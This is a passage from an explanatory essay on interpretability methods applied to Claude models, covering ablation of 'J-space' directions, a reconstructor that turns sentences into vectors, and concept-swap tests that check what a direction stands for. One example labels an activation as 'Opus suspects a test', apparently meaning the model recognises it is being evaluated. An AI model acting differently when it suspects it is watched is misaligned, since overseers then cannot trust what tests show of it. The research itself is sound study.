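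When the researchers suppressed the ten strongest J-space directions at each token, Sonnet got much worse at questions that needed a hidden intermediate step. But it still did about as well as before on a broad multiple-choice exam, and it did much better at mathematics when it could write out the steps. Anthropic's own summary therefore overstates the result when it says that Claude "lost its higher-order cognitive functions" without the J-space.

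Gurnee and colleagues describe the lens as approximate and incomplete. One reason is that it has directions only for single tokens, so a concept that takes several tokens to write has no direction of its own.

### When a sentence becomes a specification

"Opus suspects a test", given as an explanation of an activation, is a virtual abstraction: it has a name but no specification. Sampling another explanation of the same activation may produce a different sentence.

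The reconstructor can supply part of what is missing, because it turns a sentence back into a vector. Changing "reward" to "penalty" gave the researchers a direction, a token at which to add it and a prediction that odd numbers would become more common, so a test could have shown the claim to be wrong. The Jacobian lens goes further and gives each word a direction, a strength and a rule for changing it, so "spider" in the question about legs is a specified abstraction.

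Passing such a test still doesn't establish exactly what the English means. "Even numbers earn a reward" and "the user secretly prefers even numbers" could both describe a direction that makes Opus choose even numbers. To decide between them, a researcher needs a situation in which the two would lead to different answers. Gurnee and colleagues ran this kind of test by exchanging "France" for "China" in questions about the capital, the language and the continent. All three answers changed to match, which wouldn't have happened if the direction had stood only for "Paris". The exchange gave the predicted answer in 40 per cent of 192 trials with countries, months, animals and numbers. It worked best for countries and poorly for number words, so the label "France" has much better support than the label "seven".
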